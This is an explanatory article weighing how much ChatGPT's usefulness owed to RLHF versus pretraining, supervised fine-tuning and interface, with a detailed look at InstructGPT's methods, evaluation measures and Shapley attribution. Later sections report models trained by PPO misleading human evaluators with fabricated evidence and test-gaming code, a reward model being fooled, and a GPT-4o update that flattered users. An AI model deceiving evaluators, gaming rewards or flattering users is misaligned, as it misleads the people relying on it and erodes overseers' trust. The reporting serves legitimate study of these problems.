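# How much of ChatGPT's usefulness came from reinforcement learning from human feedback

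## What is RLHF, and what was ChatGPT built from?

Researchers disagree about why ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was so useful. Some credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, with turning the language model GPT-3 into a product. Others credit the underlying model, the example answers OpenAI trained it to imitate, or the free chat window.

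ChatGPT is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and writes by choosing one token after another. OpenAI first pretrained it on a very large body of text, then shaped its answers in a much shorter phase called post-training. RLHF is the last and most elaborate part of that phase. OpenAI never published an ablation of ChatGPT (an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed), so every estimate of how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's usefulness is inferred from related models. The best documented of these is InstructGPT, a family of fine-tuned GPT-3 models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes their training in detail.

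### One prompt through all the stages

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the interface through which developers send text to its models. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), illustrates the difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3 with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

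GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token in some 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from the web. The list of requests is consistent with that training, because on a web page such a line may well appear in a list of writing exercises, where another exercise is likely to follow. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, told the podcast TalkRL that a raw language model is given no indication that the user wants the best possible answer rather than a joke or a riddle. Users could get around this by putting a few worked examples before the question, but Schulman called prompting an art and tricky to get right.

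Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes the ambiguity. A contractor reads the moon-landing prompt and writes a good answer, such as two plain sentences about a rocket and the people who walked on the surface. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. The model is still learning to predict text, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies. The SFT dataset for InstructGPT held about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs. After this stage the model answers the question, but the data contains only answers to copy, so nothing in it marks a page on orbital mechanics as a poor reply to a child.

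OpenAI had contractors rank several model answers to the same prompt (between four and nine for InstructGPT). For the moon-landing prompt, a contractor might rank the plain answer first, a correct one full of engineering terms lower, and one that ignores the request last. Four ranked answers make six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until winners tend to score above losers, so the number roughly approximates a human rater's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings weren't used to train them about 70% of the time.

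In the reinforcement learning stage, the model receives the moon-landing prompt and writes a whole answer, which the reward model scores without a human reading it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model learns from its own answers, including bad ones, whereas in SFT it learned to copy answers written by people. People only have to recognize a better explanation of the moon landing than the model can already produce, not write one.

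Without a constraint, this process goes wrong because it reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. If contractors slightly preferred long answers, the explanation for the six-year-old would keep getting longer. Schulman said the model eventually finds inputs that fool the reward model, which is worse than ordinary error on unfamiliar text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the SFT model. A new phrasing has to increase the reward by more than the penalty for departing from what the SFT model would have written. They also mixed in some of the original pretraining text, which kept the model from getting worse on academic tests. Developers can then repeat the cycle by collecting new rankings of the changed model's answers and training a new reward model.

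InstructGPT's answer to the prompt begins "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The writing is unremarkable, but the answer does what the parent asked. But OpenAI didn't publish an answer from a model whose training stopped after SFT, so we can't tell from this example how much of the improvement came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI said all this took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, and suggested that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's models from public evidence, reaches the same view because the instruction data was so small, at 77,000 examples. The inference is reasonable for knowledge and skill, but it settles much less about usefulness, because a model that contains the facts of the moon landing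 is of little help if it responds with a list of further homework.

### What people mean by RLHF

In the narrow sense, RLHF is the procedure just described, which fits a reward model to human comparisons and then optimizes the language model against it by reinforcement learning. In the loose sense, it is any training that uses human ratings. OpenAI trained some of its models with RLHF in the narrow sense and several others with a method it named FeedME, which is RLHF only in the loose sense. In FeedME, raters scored model outputs for overall quality, and OpenAI fine-tuned on those that scored 7 out of 7, together with human demonstrations. The model learns to imitate these examples, but it doesn't learn to avoid lower-scoring outputs, because they are left out of the training set.

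The distinction has caught careful people out. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its author's earlier belief that the model text-davinci-002 was a product of RLHF. A comment beneath the post then reported that OpenAI had just published an index of its models, which listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the line in the same place and reserves the term "true" RLHF for the successor, text-davinci-003. (Scale AI, a data-labeling company, had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors.)

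There is a case for the loose usage. Repeatedly sampling answers, keeping the best and training on them does move the model toward higher ratings, and some researchers regard this as a simple form of reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF and post-training, describes a close relative called rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers, a reward model picks the best, and ordinary SFT follows. According to Lambert, rejection sampling, PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) pursue the same objective but differ in how they move the model toward it. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Learning from which of several answers is better, by any algorithm, can be called "preference training". Someone who says that ChatGPT needed RLHF may mean that it needed preference training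 or that it needed PPO, which is a much stronger claim.

Even training stages that look separate can overlap. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models on demonstrations but chose the final version by its score from the reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. Those comparisons therefore influenced the "SFT only" baseline, though probably not much.

"Instruction tuning" is similarly ambiguous. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* applies the term to supervised models and also to text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which it calls instruction-tuned with RLHF. It also lists FLAN and T0, two research projects from 2021, as open approximations of OpenAI's early supervised models. Both projects used multitask instruction tuning, in which researchers rewrote existing academic datasets as instructions. For example, a prompt might ask the model to label a film review positive or negative,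 and the correct reply would be one word. This training procedure is SFT, but the examples differ from OpenAI's. Contractors wrote OpenAI's demonstrations in response to open-ended requests, many of them from customers, which were much more like the moon-landing prompt than a labeling exercise. A finding that "instruction tuning" falls short of RLHF may therefore reflect the use of academic datasets and have little bearing on training with well-written demonstrations.

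### The line from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI released a series of models between 2020 and 2022, and much of the later argument consists of comparisons between neighbors in it.

| Model | Released | Starting point | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | mid-2020 | new pretraining | none |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021, probably | GPT-3 | SFT on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022, probably | GPT-3 | FeedME |
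| code-davinci-002 | first half of 2022 | new pretraining on text and code | none, by OpenAI's account |
| text-davinci-002 | first half of 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | GPT-3.5 series, reportedly code-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | unnamed GPT-3.5 model | SFT on dialogues, then RLHF with PPO |

The two dates marked "probably" are inferred by matching OpenAI's descriptions to named models. OpenAI wrote that it had deployed an earlier version of InstructGPT in January 2021 and made updated versions the default on 27 January 2022, but it didn't give their technical names. Ouyang and colleagues add that the early version had learned from demonstrations only, which fits davinci-instruct-beta. Published dates for the two models ending in 002 range from March to July 2022, but the exact month makes little difference here.

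In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI explained RLHF at length but said in a footnote that the models on the API used a "similar but slightly different training method". The later index listed text-davinci-001 under FeedME. By that index, text-davinci-003 was the first text-davinci model trained with RLHF in the narrow sense, and for most of two years OpenAI had been offering customers instruction-following models built by imitation. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning was what turned GPT-3 into a product at all, though it doesn't show how good that product was. However, OpenAI collected the top-rated outputs for FeedME from all of its models. Some may have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case imitation passed on part of RLHF's effect.

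The base model also changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* argues that code-davinci-002 was very likely not a retrained GPT-3, because its training data ran to 2021 rather than 2019 and it could take in at least twice as much text at once. A comparison of GPT-3 with ChatGPT therefore involves two base models as well as two kinds of post-training. The same work also suggests that code-davinci-002 may itself have had some instruction tuning, although OpenAI described it as a base model. If so, even comparing code-davinci-002 with its descendants would understate the effect of post-training.

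### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

According to the brief description in its launch post, OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. To collect rankings, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternatives and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train reward models, fine-tuned the chatbot against those models with PPO, and repeated the process several times. In this dialogue format, the moon-landing prompt can open a conversation, and the model must also answer the child's follow-up questions, such as why the astronauts came home.

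In the post, OpenAI disclosed only that the underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and finished training in early 2022. It gave no parameter count, number of conversations or rankings, or test results, and it published no comparison with a version that had stopped after SFT. It also did not identify the model that wrote suggestions for the trainers. If that model had been trained with RLHF, some of RLHF's influence reached ChatGPT through the demonstrations, and removing the final RLHF stage would not remove that influence.

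OpenAI made modest claims for RLHF in its launch post. It credited the method with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, a lesson it drew from earlier models. It said the dialogue format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises. It attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimization. The post does not present RLHF as the source of ChatGPT's usefulness, though a launch post is weak evidence about causes.

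### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue over how much RLHF mattered are often answering different questions. One is what each training stage added to the model OpenAI built. An ablation would answer this by having people use both the SFT model and the finished one. Such comparisons exist for InstructGPT, and raters preferred the models trained with RLHF.

RLHF may have improved the SFT model a great deal and still have been replaceable. Without it, OpenAI would have spent the money on something else, perhaps many more demonstrations, further rounds of FeedME or rejection sampling (DPO did not yet exist), and one of these might have brought most of the same improvement. Testing whether OpenAI could have done without RLHF therefore requires comparing it with its best substitute at similar cost, rather than with an SFT model that gets no further training.

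The example of text-davinci-003 suggests that RLHF alone doesn't explain why so many people came to use ChatGPT. OpenAI released that model in the same month as ChatGPT, built it from the same series of models and trained it with PPO, but it never became a household name. It was offered through the API, while ChatGPT was a free chat window where users only had to type a question. RLHF may still have been necessary, since visitors who get bad answers do not come back, but rankings by paid contractors don't measure how much the free, simple interface contributed to ChatGPT's popularity.

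## How can a chatbot's usefulness be measured and divided among training stages?

Claiming that RLHF supplied a third of ChatGPT's usefulness, or most of it, requires a numerical measure of usefulness and a rule for dividing the total among the training stages. Researchers use several measures, which give different results. Some are biased toward preference training because it optimizes nearly the same thing they measure. Dividing the total is also difficult because the gain from one stage depends on which other stages the model has already been through.

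### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI's logs are the best evidence of what people want from ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model classified one message from each conversation, so no researcher read the messages. The sample excluded minors, logged-out users and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

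By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, such as how-to advice or tutoring, 24% were requests for information, and 24% concerned writing. Programming and mathematical calculation made up only 4.2% and 3% of messages over the whole period. When messages are sorted by purpose instead of topic, 49% were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests for ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% were neither. Work accounted for 27% of messages in June 2025, down from 47% a year earlier.

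These people were using later models than the one OpenAI launched in 2022. Within a year, writing fell from 36% of their messages to 24%, and technical help fell from 12% to around 5%, perhaps because programmers had moved to other tools. The launch audience may well have asked for more code, but a test made up largely of mathematics and programming would poorly represent what either audience wanted.

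Users can also judge some replies much better than others. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarize or otherwise work on text they supplied. Someone who pastes in a blunt email and gets back a politer one can see whether it has improved. Someone who asks what to look for in a health plan doesn't know the answer, and may be pleased with a bad one. The user's preference is good evidence that the edited email is useful, but much weaker evidence that the health plan advice is.

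### What the measures count

The most common measure is rater preference. A rater reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. This works for open-ended requests, such as explaining the moon landing, that have no single correct answer. But it doesn't capture anything the rater misses, and a paid rater doesn't have to act on the answer.

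Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right, doesn't depend on a rater's judgment, but it mostly measures knowledge and skill. Researchers who test base models usually put a few solved questions in the prompt. These examples get the model to answer the question, which ordinary users rely on post-training to do. Measuring usefulness by benchmark accuracy therefore tends to attribute nearly all of it to the base model.

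Task success, such as a program that runs or a letter that gets a refund, is the measure closest to the everyday meaning of usefulness. Researchers can check a program automatically with unit tests, which confirm that given inputs produce the right outputs. They would have to follow up with the user to learn whether a letter got the refund, and they rarely do.

Another option is to count use. ChatGPT had more than a million registered users within five days of its release and more than 100 million weekly users after a year. Those people chose it freely, but the price, interface and publicity also influenced them. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per user rose over time even among people who had signed up in the same quarter. They attributed this to better models and to users slowly discovering what existing models could do. Such discoveries would increase use even if training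 did not change.

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, collects preferences from visitors instead of paid raters. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the names only after the vote, so reputation can't sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported more than 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgments. The prompts are realistic because visitors write their own, but people who enjoy comparing chatbots aren't a random sample of chatbot users.

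A cheaper method replaces the voter with another language model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) set out to improve one such test, AlpacaEval, which gives a fixed set of 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline model. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The judge is fast and consistent, but it is useful only to the extent that its choices match people's.

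### Converting win rates to Elo

Leaderboards such as Arena report scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where Arpad Elo devised it to rate players. InstructGPT's results, by contrast, are win rates, so comparing the two kinds of evidence takes a conversion. If one model wins a share w of its comparisons with another, the gap between their Elo scores is

400 · log10(w / (1 − w)).

A win rate of 50% gives a gap of 0, 60% gives 70 points, 75% gives 191 and 90% gives 382.

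The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each competitor has a single number for its strength and the odds of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. On the Elo scale, every 400 points of difference multiply the odds by ten. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

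Real preferences needn't fit this pattern. Model A might win on poems and lose on code, so its score would depend on how many people ask for poems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the comparisons must also be an unbiased sample, and that some chain of matchups must link every model to every other. An Elo gap is therefore specific to the prompts and raters that produced it, and a 100-point gain on one leaderboard can't simply be added to a 100-point gain on another.

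The conversion also changes which gains look large, so a training stage that looks minor in percentages may look important in Elo. Going from 50% to 60% adds 70 Elo points, while going from 85% to 95% adds 210.

### Length and formatting

Human and model judges both tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tested the effect by using the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as contestant and baseline, so the win rate without a prompt change is 50% by definition. When they added a sentence telling the contestant to answer with as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons. When the added sentence told it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, it won 22.9%. By the formula above, those results are more than 300 Elo points apart, even though the model's parameters were the same.

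Some of that difference may be real, since a fuller explanation often helps. To separate the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recomputed the win rate. The same model's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that lost most in the corrected ranking were open-source ones trained with RLHF, which is consistent with other evidence that preference training lengthens answers.

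However, agreement with Arena is limited reassurance, because Arena's voters like length too. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research organization that then ran the site, added length and formatting to the regression behind Arena's scores. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of bulleted or numbered lists, and headers and bold type mattered even less. With these features held constant, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined individual votes and noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks. It also noted that Claude refused slightly too many requests, which controlling for length and formatting doesn't adjust for.

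LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. A model that works through a hard problem step by step writes more and may also be right more often, so correcting the score for length can discount real quality as well as padding. The uncorrected score probably overstates how much preference training contributed, though correcting it may lead to an underestimate.

### When the leaderboard becomes the target

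Developers have good reason to train for a high Arena score. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Every score depends partly on luck in which votes a model receives, so a developer that tests many variants and publishes the best score tends to publish one that is too high. To demonstrate the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

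LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the organization that now runs the site, objects that the error margins of the two scores overlap. They do, but selecting the best of several scores exploits that noise. The main dispute is over the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the effect at about 11 points (a 51.6% win rate) after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it. Still, the simulation is weak support for the larger figure.

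A second experiment by Singh and colleagues is more relevant to dividing credit among training stages. They fine-tuned models on the same amount of data each time but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an automatic judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have favored the models as much. Still, changing only the examples used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more than doubled the score. If researchers compare a preference-trained model with an SFT model whose examples fit the test less well, they may mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the training method.

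### Approval without correctness

An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that the answers people prefer are not always the most useful. Wen and colleagues took models trained by SFT, trained them further with PPO, and asked people to judge answers from before and after the PPO training. Every question had a known answer, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

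One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program for an algorithmic problem. The models had about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one trained on Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. They chose simple tests because their evaluators had relied on tests of this kind in a pilot study.

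The evaluators were 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, didn't know which model had produced the output, and earned more for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 randomly sampled questions.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after PPO |
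|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. A study that measured only approval would have reported an improvement of 6 to 14 points from reinforcement learning. In the first case, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than they would have been by random guessing, although they used their full three minutes.

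The answers suggest why. After PPO, the reading model's arguments for wrong options were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' few tests while still failing the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead in a control experiment, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward, and optimizing that reward with reinforcement learning made the problem worse.

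The result doesn't carry over to ChatGPT directly. Wen and colleagues used small models and chose hard tasks that people struggle to check in a few minutes. The programming case had no reward model, so it isn't RLHF in the narrow sense. A rewritten email leaves much less room for a persuasive mistake. But the evaluators of the reading task had the passage in front of them, which is more than most people have when they ask ChatGPT a factual question.

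### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT itself in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

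Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage patterns with those for the old model. These users seemed to like the new model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

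The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode can't be used to estimate RLHF's contribution in 2022, because it involved a much later model and OpenAI didn't compare that model with a version that had no preference training. But it does show a problem with using preferences to test preference-trained models. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then raises the model's score on a test based on the same ratings. An SFT model may also flatter users if its demonstrations contain flattery, but it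 hasn't been optimized for the ratings. The comparison therefore favors the preference-trained model, especially when the judges share the tastes of the people who supplied the training data.

### Why RLHF's share depends on the order

Even with a perfect measure of usefulness, RLHF's share would not be a single number. In an invented example where a score out of 100 captures usefulness exactly, an older base model with no post-training scores 10. Switching to a better base model (B) raises the score to 20, adding only SFT (S) raises it to 40, and adding only preference training (P) raises it to 35. B and S together give 60, B and P give 50, as do S and P, and all three give 75.

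The three ingredients together add 65 points. How many of these belong to preference training depends on when it comes.

| Order of adding (invented scores) | Gain from B | Gain from S | Gain from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, S, P | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| B, P, S | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| S, B, P | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| S, P, B | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| P, B, S | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| P, S, B | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Average | 17.5 | 27.5 | 20 |

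P adds 25 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes last. In this example S and P partly overlap because both teach the model to answer the request instead of continuing the text, and whichever comes first gets the credit for that. P adds only 10 points to the old base model after S, but 30 to the better base model without S.

The bottom row gives each ingredient's Shapley value, which is the average gain from adding it, taken over all possible orders. These values always add up to the total. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the method for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Preference training's share is 20 of the 65 points, or 31%, which is less than S's share and slightly more than B's.

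The Shapley value is fair in that no ingredient gets more credit because of when it was added, but it is hard to apply to ChatGPT. It requires a score for each of the eight combinations, and OpenAI never released those scores. It also gives equal weight to orders that no developer would choose. OpenAI did SFT first and RLHF last, so an ablation that removed the final stage would measure the 15 points in this example. Comparing the finished model with the old base model would measure all 65, and calling that "the effect of RLHF" would overstate it by more than a factor of four.

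The shares also depend on the chosen starting point. The example begins with a pretrained model that scores 10. If it began with an untrained network, S and P would add almost nothing before pretraining, and pretraining would get a much larger share.

None of these figures shows whether OpenAI could have managed without preference training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it had spent the money for P on more demonstrations instead, raising the score of the model with B and S from 60 to 70. P would still have a Shapley value of 20 and would still add 15 points as the last stage, but going without it would have made the finished product only 5 points worse.

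## What did InstructGPT show when a small tuned model beat a large base model?

Ouyang and colleagues reported in their abstract that OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI had trained the small model with both SFT and RLHF and the large one with neither, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference, or conclude that RLHF alone is worth more than a hundredfold increase in size. Other results from the same experiment better separate the two effects.

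### How the experiment worked

Ouyang and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-3 at each of three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters). One version had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Another, PPO, also had reinforcement learning, and a third, PPO-ptx, mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Unless they state otherwise, "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx. They compared these models with plain GPT-3 and with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt, a fixed prefix meant to make it follow instructions.

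The roughly 40 contractors who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs also did the main evaluations. OpenAI had picked them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers'. The three training stages used different sets of prompts.

| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
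| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | nothing, since the reward model scored the answers |

The customers had typed their prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, while using earlier versions of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. For the final test, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. About 46% of the API prompts they categorized were requests for writing such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas, and only 8% were chat, the format ChatGPT later adopted.

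### The reward model's loss

Training the reward model means adjusting its parameters, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −1/C(K,2) · E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the answer that lost, and r_θ is the score the reward model gives each answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that y_w wins. E is the average over the contractors' comparisons. K is the number of answers in a ranking, and C(K,2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs it contains, so a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

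If the two answers get equal scores, σ gives 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the winner scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss is therefore largest when the reward model scores the wrong answer much higher. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this.

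The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies Elo scores. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. When PPO raises the reward, it therefore raises the estimated chance that a contractor will prefer the answer in a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues' main measure at the end was also how often contractors preferred a model's answers. Training a product this way is sensible if contractors' choices are a good guide to what customers want, but it also gives the PPO models an advantage on this test that they might not have on another.

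### The objective for reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the language model's own parameters, φ, change to make this quantity as large as possible:

objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β · log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · E[log π_RL(z)]

The first average is over customer prompts x and the answers y that the model in training writes to them. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that this model assigns to its answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model it started from assigns to the same answer. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the model has moved from the SFT model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

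If the model writes a 50-token answer and each token is twice as probable as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's two probabilities is 50 × 0.69, or about 35. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.7 points. When they tried β values of 0 and 2, contractors rated the resulting models poorly.

In the second average, z is a passage of pretraining text (the original formula reuses the letter x). This term rises when the model still predicts such text well. Its weight, γ, is 27.8 for PPO-ptx and 0 for plain PPO.

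Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of language model, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. The InstructGPT model in the headline result has 1.3 billion parameters and runs without the reward model after training, but it learned from the scores of that network, which is more than four times its size.

### What the contractors preferred

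At the full 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% (±3 points) of direct comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt in 71% (±4 points). Overall, plain GPT-3 ranked lowest, then prompted GPT-3, then the SFT models, and the PPO models ranked highest. Ouyang and colleagues described each step as a significant improvement. Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

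One of the paper's examples shows how a model could win these comparisons. A contractor wrote a prompt asking for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 responded with the baking time and temperature. InstructGPT repeated a baking instruction and then gave a flawed but usable list of ingredients, with quantities that the recipe didn't contain, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef.

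A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors whose data trained it. This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT won only because it had learned the tastes of particular people. However, the second group came from the same vendors, so its preferences are weaker evidence of what the general public would have preferred.

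The prompts might also have been unfair to GPT-3, because people had written them for models that followed instructions. So Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, many of which set up a pattern for the model to continue. The results did not change significantly, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

The evidence for the headline result is less direct than the evidence for the two percentages above. The paper's main chart shows how often each model beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did so more often than GPT-3. The paper gives no head-to-head win rate for the small InstructGPT model against GPT-3.

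For judging RLHF, a more important comparison would be GPT-3 against the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model. If the small SFT model also beats GPT-3, then about 13,000 demonstrations were enough to produce the headline result, and RLHF only widened the margin. If it loses, the result depended on something in the later stage. Ouyang and colleagues plotted the small SFT model's win rate but didn't print the number or discuss this comparison. The ranking of the methods doesn't show which model wins either, because a small model trained by a better method can still lose to a large model trained by a worse one.

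### InstructGPT against its own SFT baseline

Isolating the effect of RLHF requires comparing two models of the same size, both with SFT and only one with RLHF. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with "our baseline", plus or minus 2 points. They describe the baseline elsewhere as the SFT model with 175 billion parameters, and the sentence with the 73.4% figure also mentions "our SFT baseline". The figure is therefore almost certainly how often contractors preferred the finished model to an SFT model of the same size. However, the paper mentions it only in passing, and the version published at the NeurIPS conference omits it.

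A win rate of nearly three in four is a large improvement for a final stage of training. It is also much better evidence about RLHF than the headline comparison, since it excludes the gains from SFT. But reinforcement learning was not the only difference between the two models.

The biggest difference is in the human data. The SFT model used 13,000 demonstrations, while the PPO model relied on those plus rankings for 33,000 prompts. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of PPO and the additional human labeling.

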